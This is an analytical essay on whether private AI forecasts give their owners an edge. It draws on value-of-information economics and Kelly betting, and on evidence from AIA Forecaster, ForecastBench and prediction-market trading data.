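All these estimates concern questions that somebody has already written down. Hatch says a forecast is only as good as the question behind it. Alexander gives the example of a pandemic like COVID-19 that is so unexpected that nobody has thought to open a market on it. An AI that raised such a question could help its owner more than one that moved an existing forecast from 50% to 54%.

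The Brier score barely changes with this kind of improvement. Suppose a pandemic has a 5% chance of starting this year, and a government that has never considered it acts as though the chance were zero. Its expected score is 0.05. If an adviser persuades it that the chance is 5%, the government gains a reason to stockpile masks, but its expected score improves only to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that the most important things to forecast, such as scientific breakthroughs and geopolitical shocks, are often ones nobody anticipated. They therefore trained language models on about 50,000 questions that another model had written from news articles, without giving a list of possible answers. One question in this format asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025, and the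 model had to give both a name and a probability. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger commercial ones on questions about events between May and August 2025.

This is progress toward forecasting the unexpected, but the model still received the questions. It had to produce Yulia Svyrydenko's name, but it didn't have to identify that Ukraine was about to change its prime minister. An AI's owner might gain the most over rivals if the AI could also find the questions. Rivals can hire superforecasters or check a prediction market when they know a question matters, but they have no reason to do so for a question they have never thought of.

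## When is a private forecast worth having?

A private forecast is worth having only if its owner can act differently because of it and other people's reactions don't cancel the benefit. An AI can therefore be much more accurate than its rivals and still give its owner no advantage. Statisticians, economists and game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Their results concern private information in general, so they also apply to AI forecasts.

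### A forecast has to change a decision

Suppose a company is considering an action that gains 100 if some event happens and loses 100 if it doesn't. Doing nothing gains 0. If the event has probability p, the action gains 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, on average, so the company should act only if p is above 50%. The public odds are 48%. At those odds the action would lose 4 on average, so a company with no other information would not act. But this company has a private AI forecast, based on better information, that gives a probability of 54%. It acts and gains 8 on average instead of 0, so the forecast is worth 8.

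Now suppose the public odds are 54% and the private forecast is 62%. The gap is larger than before, and the action gains 24 on average. But the company would have acted on the public odds anyway, so the private forecast is worth nothing. As Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, "Information is of value only if it can affect action."

The company must decide whether to pay for a forecaster before it knows what the forecast will be. Suppose the public odds are 48% and the private forecast is equally likely to be 54% or 42%. The company will act only if the forecast is 54%, when its expected gain is 8, so the forecaster is worth half of that, or 4. Perfect foresight would be worth 48, because the company would act only when the event was going to happen, gaining 100 on 48% of occasions. If the public odds were 80% and the private forecast were either 74%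 or 86%, the forecaster would be worth nothing, since the company would act in both cases.

Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, studied how to compare two sources of information. His best-known result, summarised in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014), is about a person deciding alone. One source is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if the other is equivalent to the first with noise added (statisticians call this "garbling"). Suppose a clerk swaps the company's forecasts of 54% and 42% a quarter of the time. A report of 54% then means a true chance of only 0.75 × 54% + 0.25 × 42% = 51%, and the forecaster's value falls from 4 to 1.

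Many pairs of forecasters don't fit this pattern, and which forecaster is better depends on the decision. Suppose an event has a 50% chance. Forecaster A gives 70% half the time and 30% the other half. Forecaster B gives 100% a tenth of the time, when it has found conclusive evidence, and about 44% otherwise. Both are calibrated, and A has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.22. For the company's decision, A is worth 20 and B is worth 10. But if a wrong decision costs 900 instead of 100, acting makes sense only when the chance is above 90%. A is then worth nothing, and B is still worth 10. A buyer who picks the top system on a leaderboard could therefore get the one that is less useful for their decision.

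The statistician Leonard Savage argued that extra information can't lower the result a lone decision-maker should expect, because they are always free to ignore it. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler disputes this for people who can give only a range of probabilities, but accepts that Savage's argument holds under its usual assumptions.

### Many small bets

A company that acts on a 54% forecast still loses 46% of the time. The edge becomes much more valuable if the company can use it repeatedly and reinvest the winnings.

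*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are evenly matched, so others offer even odds. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler can bet everything on each game and double the money every time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but it almost always ends in ruin. With a wire that is right 54% of the time, ten such bets multiply average wealth by 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.2, but the chance of having any money left is only 0.54¹⁰, or 0.2%.

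Kelly's solution was to choose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a gambler wins with probability q and always stakes a fraction f of their wealth, the average growth per bet, in natural logarithms, is

g = q ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

On even-money bets, a gambler's wealth grows fastest when the fraction staked is f = 2q − 1, where q is the chance of winning. A gambler with a 54% chance of winning should therefore stake 8% of their money each time. Staking 16% would remove essentially all the growth.

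| Chance of winning each bet | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical wealth after 100 independent bets | Chance of ending no richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8% | 0.0032 | 1.4 times the start | about 38% |
| 62% | 24% | 0.029 | 18 times | about 13% |
| 64% | 28% | 0.040 | 53 times | about 9% |

The 64% row matches Alexander's lowest estimate of how good AI could become, assuming the AI bets on whichever side it thinks more likely. A 53-fold gain is implausible because nobody would keep offering even odds to someone who won so often. Kelly noted that repeated profitable bets push the odds toward the true probability, and thought the same probably happened in the stock market.

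For small edges, the growth rate is roughly twice the square of the edge, where the edge is how far the chance of winning exceeds 50%. Raising the chance of winning from 54% to 62% triples the edge and makes the growth rate about nine times as high, so about 900 bets at 54% would earn as much as 100 at 62%. An AI that can cheaply forecast thousands of questions may therefore be worth more to a trading firm than a slightly more accurate one that can forecast only a few.

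These calculations assume that the bets are independent. If all 100 depend on whether the central bank cuts interest rates, they amount to one bet, and the gambler should stake 8% on the whole set. Trading costs can also erase most of the gain. If a contract with a 54% chance of paying $1 costs 52 cents instead of 50, the growth rate falls by three quarters, and 100 bets typically earn 8% instead of 38%; at 54 cents, the edge is gone. The market must also be liquid enough for the gambler to place large bets without moving the price. A fund with $1 billion that followed Kelly's rule at 54% would need someone to take the other side of an $80 million bet.

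Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Over 100 weeks, he makes an average of $8 if he wins 54% of his bets and $24 if he wins 62%. Many important decisions resemble this case more than the private wire, and some happen only once. A company deciding on a merger, or a government deciding on a war, can't make the same choice a hundred times and let the gains outweigh the losses. A six-point improvement in the odds may still be worth a lot if the stakes are huge, but most of the risk remains.

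### When rivals know who is informed

Savage's argument fails when other people can respond to what someone knows. Wheeler uses an example from the economist Martin Osborne, retold here with a buyer and a seller. The buyer places a large or a small order. The seller can offer fair terms or try one of two tricks, only one of which works under current conditions. A large order on fair terms gives each side a payoff of 2. If the order is large and the seller tries the trick that works, the seller gets 3 and the buyer gets nothing. If the seller tries the wrong trick, both get nothing. A small order always gives the buyer 1.

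If the seller doesn't know which trick works, guessing would earn 1.5 on average, so the seller does better by offering fair terms. The buyer can work this out and places a large order. But if the buyer knows that the seller has found out which trick works, they expect to be cheated and place a small order.

| What the seller knows | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Not which trick works | 2 | 2 |
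| Which trick works, and the buyer is aware of this | 0.75 | 1 |
| Which trick works, but the buyer is unaware of this | 3 | 0 |

The 0.75 depends on how much the seller earns from a small order, but under Osborne's assumptions it can't exceed 1.5. Promising to ignore the information wouldn't help the seller, because once the buyer had placed a large order, the seller would do better by using the trick. If the buyer didn't know that the seller had the information, the seller would gain from it instead of losing.

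Something similar happens with used cars, an example from the economist George Akerlof that Wheeler also describes. Dealers know which of their cars are bad, and customers know this, so some refuse to buy at all. Dealers responded with certificates and warranties. Others might likewise refuse to trade with a firm famous for its AI if they suspected that it only offered to trade when the price was wrong.

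Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, paired subjects, showed them two possible games, and offered each person free information about which one they would play. Each player learned whether the other had accepted. Some subjects turned the information down, and the researchers found that these subjects understood that the other player could become more cooperative on seeing that they had declined it.

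A better-informed player can also do worse because a rival exploits how they will respond. Bertschinger and colleagues give the example of two firms choosing how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm must commit first and the other sees its choice, the first produces 6. The second firm's best response is to produce 3, so the first earns 18 and the second, though better informed, earns 9. When they choose at the same time, neither firm can exploit the other in this way, because neither sees the other's choice.

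Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* gives a more extreme example, in which foresight is a disadvantage. Two drivers race toward each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who knows that the opponent can foresee every choice can commit to going straight, so the opponent has to swerve or crash. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* counts six games in which omniscience hurts the player who has it. But Brams and Kilgour's *Stabilizing unstable outcomes in prediction games* shows that in some games, a player with a reputation for good predictions can bring about a cooperative outcome that ordinary play would not sustain.

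Knowing more about the world also doesn't guarantee knowing what a less-informed rival will do. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes two players deciding whether to invest in a project. If both invest, each earns the project's value. If only one invests, that player earns the value minus 1. Suppose the value is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. One player knows the value exactly. The other sees only a signal, which is bad if the value is −1, good if it is 2, and randomly good or bad if it is 0.75.

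The poorly informed player does best by following the signal, and the informed player does best by investing at 0.75 or 2. When the value is 0.75, the informed player invests alone half the time and loses 0.25. The other player never invests alone. Over all three values, the informed player averages 0.75 and the poorly informed one about 0.79. Awaya and Krishna point out that this compares the two players, so it doesn't show that the informed player would gain by knowing less. They also found that the ranking can reverse when the values at which coordination matters most are lower.

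*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples in which information helped both players, only its recipient, only the other player, or neither. The main exception is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) proves that more information can't hurt a player in such a game, and Bassan and colleagues add that the players must start with the same beliefs. That result protects a player whose opponent has to keep playing, but an investor who suspects that a rival has a better forecaster can refuse to trade.

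Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that the usual examples compare two different games. When a seller becomes better informed and the buyer finds out, both players' knowledge changes. Neyman instead puts both situations inside one larger game and improves only one player's information. In equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, that player can't be worse off. On this view, the seller in Osborne's example loses because of what the buyer learns. Secrecy may therefore matter as much as accuracy to the owner of an AI forecaster. The same problem can arise when states bargain, since governments watch each other for signs of what they know.

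### Private gain without public gain

Hirshleifer showed that a forecast can make its owner rich without making society better off. In one of his examples, everyone owns the same amount of corn, and next year has two possible outcomes, which can be pictured as a good harvest and a bad one. The good harvest has a 60% chance and gives each person 200 units of corn, while the bad one has a 40% chance and gives each person 80. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit if the harvest is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5, because corn would be scarce.

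Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. They know their 80 bad-harvest claims are worthless, so they sell them for 40 units of today's corn and use that to buy 133 extra good-harvest claims. They end up with 333 units next year instead of 200. Their whole gain comes from the people they traded with. If everyone had learned the news at once, prices would have changed, but nobody would have had any more corn. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the news, even though an individual would pay a lot to get it first.

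Public news can be useful when people still have time to change what they produce. Hirshleifer supposed that each person could give up one unit of today's corn for either 25 more units in a good harvest or 24 more in a bad one. At market prices, the 25 units are worth 7.5 and the 24 units are worth 12, so everyone invests for a bad harvest. If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, they switch, and each gets 25 more units instead of none.

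But someone who learns this privately will still invest for the bad harvest, because they can sell the 24 worthless claims for 12 and use the money to buy 40 good-harvest claims. Production is therefore as wasteful as it was before the secret forecast. After placing their bets, the forecast's owner has an incentive to publish it, since they profit when the price moves. So speculation can eventually give everyone the information, but only after the speculator has taken a share of other people's wealth.

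These private gains can lead people to spend too much on forecasting. Hirshleifer compared the problem to a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces only $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. If several owners each expect to make $90 by betting on their own horse, they will pay for the race together, although they can't all be right. Trading firms that each believe they have the best AI could waste money in the same way.

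Hirshleifer also applied the idea to inventors. Eli Whitney spent years trying to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, but he could have used his early knowledge of the invention to speculate in cotton or the land that grew it. An AI lab that has tested an unreleased model could also speculate on the companies that the model will help or harm. Hirshleifer thought such profits had limits. An inventor may have little money to invest and may find it hard to prove to a buyer that the information is genuine. Other events can also move the price, so even someone with perfect knowledge of the invention could lose money on cotton.

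Early public news can even make people worse off by preventing them from insuring each other. Suppose one farmer will earn 100 if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry, and the opposite is true for a neighbour. The two outcomes are equally likely. If they agree to share their income, each is guaranteed 50. But if a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share and the other is left with nothing.

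If each farmer values money at its square root, which is a simple way to represent a dislike of risk, then an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only as much as a certain 25. Each would therefore pay up to 25 to delay the forecast until after the agreement. Hirshleifer called this added danger "distributive risk" and concluded that a whole community might pay someone who knew the future to keep quiet. The forecast does no such harm if it arrives after people have insured themselves. Its benefits may also outweigh the loss, for example if it gives the unlucky farmer time to plant a different crop.

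### Why prices reveal private forecasts

If a private forecast earns more than it costs, other traders have a reason to buy one too. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this with a risky asset whose return has one part that traders can learn by paying a fixed cost and another that nobody can learn. Traders who pay for the information buy when it is good, which raises the price, and sell when it is bad, which lowers it.

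The other traders can see the price for free. They know from experience that a high price usually means good news, so they learn some of what the informed traders know. They can't learn all of it because the price also moves for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the asset's supply. Economists call these movements noise.

The market reaches equilibrium when informed traders, after paying for their information, can expect to do as well as uninformed ones. If they did better, more people would buy the information. Prices would then reveal more of it, and the informed traders would have fewer uninformed ones to profit from. If they did worse, some would stop buying it. So in this model, a forecaster that anyone can buy at the same price gives its owner no lasting advantage after costs.

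Prices can't reveal all information, however. If they did, nobody would pay for information they could get from prices for free. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no information, and the first person to buy it could profit. Without noise, there may therefore be no equilibrium. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise (2026)* shows that this problem disappears under a different assumption about how wealth affects traders' willingness to take risks. Prices then reveal only part of the information even without noise, so buying it remains worthwhile.

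Grossman and Stiglitz derived a formula for how much prices reveal when some traders buy the information and others don't:

share revealed = 1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n.

Here c is the cost of the information, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The quality of the information, n, is the variance of the part of the return that traders can learn divided by the variance of the part they can't. The share revealed is the squared correlation between the price and the information, so at 100% anyone could work out the information from the price.

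Suppose n is 0.25, so the information explains a fifth of the variation in returns. If a × c is 0.05, prices reveal about 58% of the information. Halving the cost raises this share to 79%, and cutting the original cost by 90% raises it to 96%. When the information is better, people who don't buy it also learn a larger share of it from prices. If it explains half of the variation instead of a fifth, at the original cost, the share rises from 58% to 89%. The formula doesn't include the amount of noise because noise has two effects that cancel out. More noise makes the information easier to hide, but it also leads more traders to buy the information.

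When information is cheap enough, even if it isn't free, every trader buys it and none has an advantage over the others. Trade also shrinks, because people with the same forecast have less reason to bet against each other. This is the likely result if accurate AI forecasts become cheap and similar. A trader would still need them to avoid losing to everyone else, but could beat the market only with something the others' forecasts lacked.

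The model assumes that each trader is too small to affect the price. That wouldn't be true of a single lab or fund whose forecaster was far better than anyone else's. The owner's purchases would raise the price, so it would have reason to buy slowly or hold back. It might keep its advantage for longer than the traders in the model, but it couldn't bet as much as Kelly's gambler, who can place any stake at fixed odds.

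*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading (2026)* applies the same theory to AI that reads financial news. Everyone can see the news, but some of it is hard to interpret because of legal qualifications, conditional statements or small changes in numbers. A language model is profitable on such articles only if it turns them into useful probabilities more cheaply or accurately than competing investors do. The paper therefore predicts the largest gains from complicated articles and from shares that people trade less often, whose prices adjust slowly. Real trading results may not bear this out. Even if they do, a large fund can invest the least in those less-traded shares before its own purchases move the price.

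## Do private AI forecasts beat financial and prediction markets?

An AI forecaster gives its owner a trading edge only if its forecasts contain information that the market price doesn't reflect. No public test has yet shown an AI clearly beating heavily traded markets on its own. But combining an AI's forecast with the market price can be more accurate than using the price alone, and several owners of AI forecasters report large trading profits.

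### Bridgewater's test against the market

The most detailed comparison is in AIA Forecaster, which Bridgewater published in November 2025. The system runs ten search agents on each question and averages their forecasts. A supervisor agent's answer replaces that average only when the supervisor reports high confidence. Finally, the system makes the forecast more extreme by raising the odds to a power of about 1.73.

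Alur and colleagues measured how much each step helped on ForecastBench questions. A single agent had a Brier score of 0.1182, and averaging ten agents lowered it to 0.1140. Adding the supervisor lowered it to 0.1125, and adding the correction brought the full system to 0.1076. The correction helped most, although it is one line of arithmetic that any rival could copy.

ForecastBench includes questions that few investors care about, such as chess players' ratings. The researchers therefore built a harder test from 322 markets on a popular prediction platform, covering politics, economics and AI. All the markets settled between April 2 and May 23, 2025, and each had been open for at least a week, with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The researchers asked for forecasts on five dates while each market was open, which made 1,610 questions.

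| Test | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 questions from busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 76 ForecastBench market questions (AI saw the price) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| 64 live markets (AI did not see the price) | 0.100 | 0.111 | not reported |

On the 1,610 questions, the AI trailed the market by about two points on the Brier Index. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time (p = 0.057). The evidence for a gap is probably weaker than this suggests, because the calculation treats the questions as independent when each group of five shares one outcome.

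The researchers then looked for the mixture of the two forecasts with the lowest Brier score. The best mixture gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the AI 0.33. If the market probability was 60% and the AI's was 75%, the combined forecast would be about 65%. This mixture scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so adding the AI forecast very likely improved on the market forecast alone.

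Results were different on ForecastBench's market questions, where the AI had a weight of 0.87 in the best mixture and did better alone than in the mixture. Even without seeing the price, it beat the market, scoring 0.085 against 0.096. But there were only 76 of these questions, and some came from platforms that don't use real money.

Another weakness of tests on past events is that the AI's searches may turn up the outcome. One search for a share price as of July 2024 returned a page with a live price from July 2025. Such a leak would make the AI seem to have information that the market lacked. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained a leak. When they replaced the AI's forecast with 50% on every ForecastBench question with several suspicious results, its score worsened by 0.0007, far less than the gain of about 0.005 from combining the AI's forecasts with the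 market's. That check didn't cover the 1,610 market questions, where leaks may have been more or less common.

In August 2025, the researchers avoided the problem by having the AI forecast the outcomes of markets that were still open. Its forecasts scored slightly better than the market prices on the 64 markets that closed by August 26. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the sample contained only markets that settled within about eleven days.

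### A reanalysis of ForecastBench

*The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants did worse than the market price. It also tested whether any entrant had beaten the price by more than luck. The test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring that a forecaster with no edge has beaten the price. Ninety entrants were not clearly worse than the price, so luck alone could put about two of them significantly ahead. Two entrants were significantly ahead, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Neither remained so after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises the standard of proof so that only about 5% of declared winners should be false.

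This correction may be too strict for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Tested alone, Cassi had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters had one of 0.017. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it was already near the top of the same leaderboard, so luck may have helped it get selected. The superforecasters' result is more convincing because the institute recruited them before anyone knew the outcomes, but it depends on only 57 questions.

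*The Copier Line* says the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but they were compared with a newer price. ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due and scores them against the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they saw. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entrants scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. Still, a trader has to buy at today's price, so the newer price is the right comparison for judging a trading edge.

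Many entrants were also much weaker than a hedge fund's private system would be. ForecastBench's own runs of general models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without a market price, barely better than forecasting 50% on every question. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it. When these models departed from the price, they mostly made their forecasts less accurate.

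### How a forecaster can lose to the price and still improve it

Suppose a market prices each of 100 events at 50%. An AI gives 90% to half of them and 10% to the other half. Of the first half, 60% happen, and of the second, 40% do. The AI is badly overconfident, and its Brier score of 0.33 is worse than the market's 0.25. But it correctly identified which events were more likely. Moving each price a quarter of the way toward the AI's forecast gives 60% and 40%, which lowers the market's score to 0.24. A trader who paid 50 cents for each contract the AI favoured would win 60% of the time.

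Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule. Let *d* be the AI's forecast minus the price, and let *e* be the price minus the outcome (1 or 0). If a trader moves the price a fraction λ of the way toward the AI's forecast, the Brier score becomes

B + 2λM + λ²A,

where B is the price's own score, M is the average of *d* × *e*, and A is the average of *d*². The best fraction is λ = −M/A, which improves the score by M²/A. M is negative when the AI tends to be above prices that are too low and below prices that are too high. So an AI can be useful even if it is less accurate than the market, as long as its disagreements tend to point in the right direction.

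The rule also shows how far AIA Forecaster disagreed with the market. Using the AI alone means setting λ to 1, so 2M + A equals the difference between the two scores, 0.1258 − 0.1106 = 0.0152. The AI's weight of 0.33 in the best mixture means that M = −0.33A. A is therefore about 0.045, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of 21 percentage points. The predicted score for the best mixture is 0.106, the same as Alur and colleagues reported.

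A third of 21 points is 7, so by the mixture's estimate, a $1 contract was typically mispriced by about 7 cents. If the true weight were 0.12, the bottom of the confidence interval, that estimate would fall to about 2.5 cents. Trading fees and the gap between buying and selling prices could take much of that.

Tiwari and colleagues compared four open-weight models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The models couldn't search and didn't see the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet combining the models with those forecasts improved the score by 3.35%. When a model saw the existing forecast before answering, combining the two helped only about half as much. An owner would therefore get more new information from an AI by asking for its forecast before showing it the market price.

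The improvements were larger in markets with few traders, where there is also less money to be made. Anyone can download these four models, so they give nobody a private advantage. A stronger system's advantage probably comes largely from its search. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave Claude models only the text of Polymarket questions, and the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who knew only how often such events happened would have scored about 0.216.

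### Claims of trading profits

The profits reported by owners of private forecasters are stronger evidence than any of this, if they are real. According to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen's founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, the largest prediction market in the United States. That multiplies the original money by about 57,000, which means doubling it about every two weeks.

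Luck is unlikely to explain turning $35 into $2 million. In a fair game, the chance of doing so is at most 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy, so a lucky winner would be unsurprising only if tens of thousands of people had tried. But the report of this gain comes from the founder, and Astral Codex Ten accepted it without describing any check of the accounts.

Even if the claim is true, the founder couldn't do it again. The same percentage gain would turn $2 million into more than $110 billion. The founder said that the easy money on Kalshi was limited, that the AI had already taken it, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left. A gambler can double $35 many times without anyone noticing, but doubling $2 million requires other traders to lose $2 million, and each further doubling requires them to lose twice as much as the last.

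The founder of FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which bets on some shares and against others so that its returns don't depend on the whole market rising. Astral Codex Ten's report of the claim doesn't give the amount invested, the period or the risks taken. If the portfolio's annual returns had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 5% of such portfolios run without skill would beat their expected return by at least 25 points in a given year. The company also claims similar success on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, which would make luck a less likely explanation if true.

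Bridgewater states in *AIA Labs* that its AI systems manage billions of dollars and generate alpha, meaning returns beyond the reward for taking market risk. Nobody could invest billions by exploiting small pricing errors on Kalshi, so this would be the most important of the three claims if the returns were large. But Bridgewater gives no figures for them.

Hedgeweek reported in *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026) that the firm's main fund did well in the first nine months of the year. AI runs a different fund. The main fund uses tools and ideas from the AI lab, but it also draws on human investors and fifty years of Bridgewater's own research, so we can't tell from its return what the AI contributed.

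### Profit without better forecasts

A trader can make money without forecasting any better than the market. Someone who reads an announcement a few seconds before other traders can buy at the old price, even if they would all agree on the new probability. This speed is valuable for trading but would help much less with a decision that takes months, such as whether to build a factory.

An AI can also cover far more markets than a person. According to Astral Codex Ten, a human may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out the odds, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. At 200 markets a week for 30 weeks, a profit of $2 million would need an average gain of $333 per market, so the AI wouldn't have to beat a good human on any one of them.

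Some profits come from other people's predictable mistakes. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found that Kalshi's prices were fairly accurate but that gamblers paid too much for unlikely outcomes. In data on 300,000 contracts, those priced below 10 cents won far less often than their buyers needed to break even. If a 5-cent contract pays out $1 only 3% of the time, someone who sells thousands of them earns 2 cents on each, on average, without any special insight into the events.

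Inside information can be worth more than any of these. *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, describes two criminal cases involving Polymarket. Prosecutors accuse a US soldier of making more than $400,000 by using secret information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They accuse a Google employee of making more than $1.2 million with internal data about the year's most popular searches. If the accusations are true, neither person needed a better forecasting method. If an AI lab or a government also profited from its secrets, outsiders might wrongly attribute the profits to its AI's forecasts.

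### Who loses to the professionals

The same analysis estimates that ordinary users of Kalshi lost $583.5 million between its launch in July 2021 and May 2026. The researchers examined more than 400 million trades, worth over $32 billion, and separated "makers", who post offers, from "takers", who accept them. Takers lost about 1.8% of the total amount traded. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of their losses, or 64%.

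This estimate treats all takers as ordinary users and nearly all makers as professionals. That is only roughly true, since a hedge fund can accept an offer and an amateur can post one. But other evidence also suggests that professionals make most of the money. The American Prospect cites a study in which Kalshi's takers lost an average of 1.12% on each trade while makers gained the same amount. Takers came out ahead in Kalshi's early days, before it had institutional market makers. The Roosevelt Institute cites research showing that the top 1% of Polymarket users captured 76.5% of all gains. CBS News reported in *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* that more than half of the accounts that bet on the 2026 midterm elections lost money.

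None of these studies separates losses to AI from losses to other professionals. Some traders use AI, and one firm spent more than $200,000 a year on data feeds, AI coding agents and servers. But most of the reported losses came from sports, and many came from bets on unlikely outcomes, where a patient seller can profit with fairly simple software.

Trade data has also become harder to get. In May 2026, the data company Dune, an official Kalshi partner, ended free public access to its detailed records of Kalshi trades, and it now charges $40,000 for them. A trading firm can easily afford this to study other traders' mistakes, but most of those traders can't.

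### How far institutions have moved in

*Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports company figures showing that institutional trading rose from $622.7 million in April to $26.3 billion in October. The number of institutional accounts that had traded grew from 312 to 822. These figures exclude market makers, so institutions' full involvement is larger.

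Little of this growth seems to come from forecasts about the economy. Sports contracts and combination bets, which pay only if several events all happen, made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20. Finance and economics together made up less than 1%. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that institutions come to make markets, to take the other side of combination bets, or to profit from small traders' biases. A firm can do all three without forecasting wars or interest rates better than other professionals.

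Large investment firms are still experimenting with prediction markets. AQR told Chernikova that it was exploring whether its models suited these markets. Franklin Templeton feeds the prices to an AI analyst but doesn't bet. One broker arranged trades of up to $7 million, though most were between $100,000 and $250,000. A $100 billion fund with an excellent election forecast could therefore make some money on Kalshi, but it would probably have to trade shares, bonds or currencies to make an amount that mattered to it. Those markets are much larger, but their prices also move for reasons other than the election.

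### Business strategy outside finance

Companies also use forecasts to decide what to build or buy, usually without a market price from which to infer the odds. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested AI on a decision of this kind in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All the forecasts were made between October 31 and November 2, 2025, before the fundraising ended.

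The participants read summaries of about 500 words that left out the projects' names. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers split the same comparisons among 346 managers recruited online, then combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without AI or search engines.

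| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | more than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The last column compares the money raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest with the money raised by the five that did best. The managers' overall ranking was barely better than chance, but they picked the top projects about as well as many of the models did. Projects raised anywhere from $10 to $481,926, so an investor who found the few big successes could still do well after getting the order of the others wrong.

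The experiment gives good evidence that models can beat typical managers at ranking projects from written summaries, but weaker evidence that they can beat experts. The gap between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063. The researchers also tested about 20 models but only three investors, so the best model had more chances to be lucky. The models that did well on the first sample also tended to do well on a second sample of 26 projects, though all with somewhat lower correlations. The researchers didn't test people on the second sample.

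The summaries also left out how much money each project had already raised. A test of judgment had to omit this figure, but a real investor could have seen it on Kickstarter, and it was probably one of the best clues available. The people the models beat therefore lacked the closest thing to a market price, and the models might have had a much smaller lead, or none, over someone who could see it.

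Csaszar and colleagues cite a common theory that companies earn above-normal profit either by predicting the value of resources or opportunities better than rivals do, or by luck. Suppose several companies bid for a patent that will earn $100 million. If they all know this, competition pushes the price close to $100 million and the winner makes almost no profit. If the others expect only $60 million, a company that correctly expects $100 million can buy the patent for slightly more than $60 million and gain nearly $40 million. A company that wrongly expects $100 million would also win the auction, but it would lose money if the others' estimate was right.

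One such purchase could earn twenty times what Preseen's founder reportedly made in seven months of betting. But the company would need much more capital and couldn't spread its risk over thousands of small bets.

Any rival could have paid to use Gemini too. Most of the GPT-5 models in the experiment produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Bidders who all used models like these would tend to value the same patents highly and bid up the price. Csaszar and colleagues expect the advantage to shift to companies with private data, better questions and the ability to act quickly. For example, a drug company with unpublished trial results could still value a patent more accurately than a rival that used the same AI without them.

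## Would better forecasts on one side help a state in diplomacy or war?

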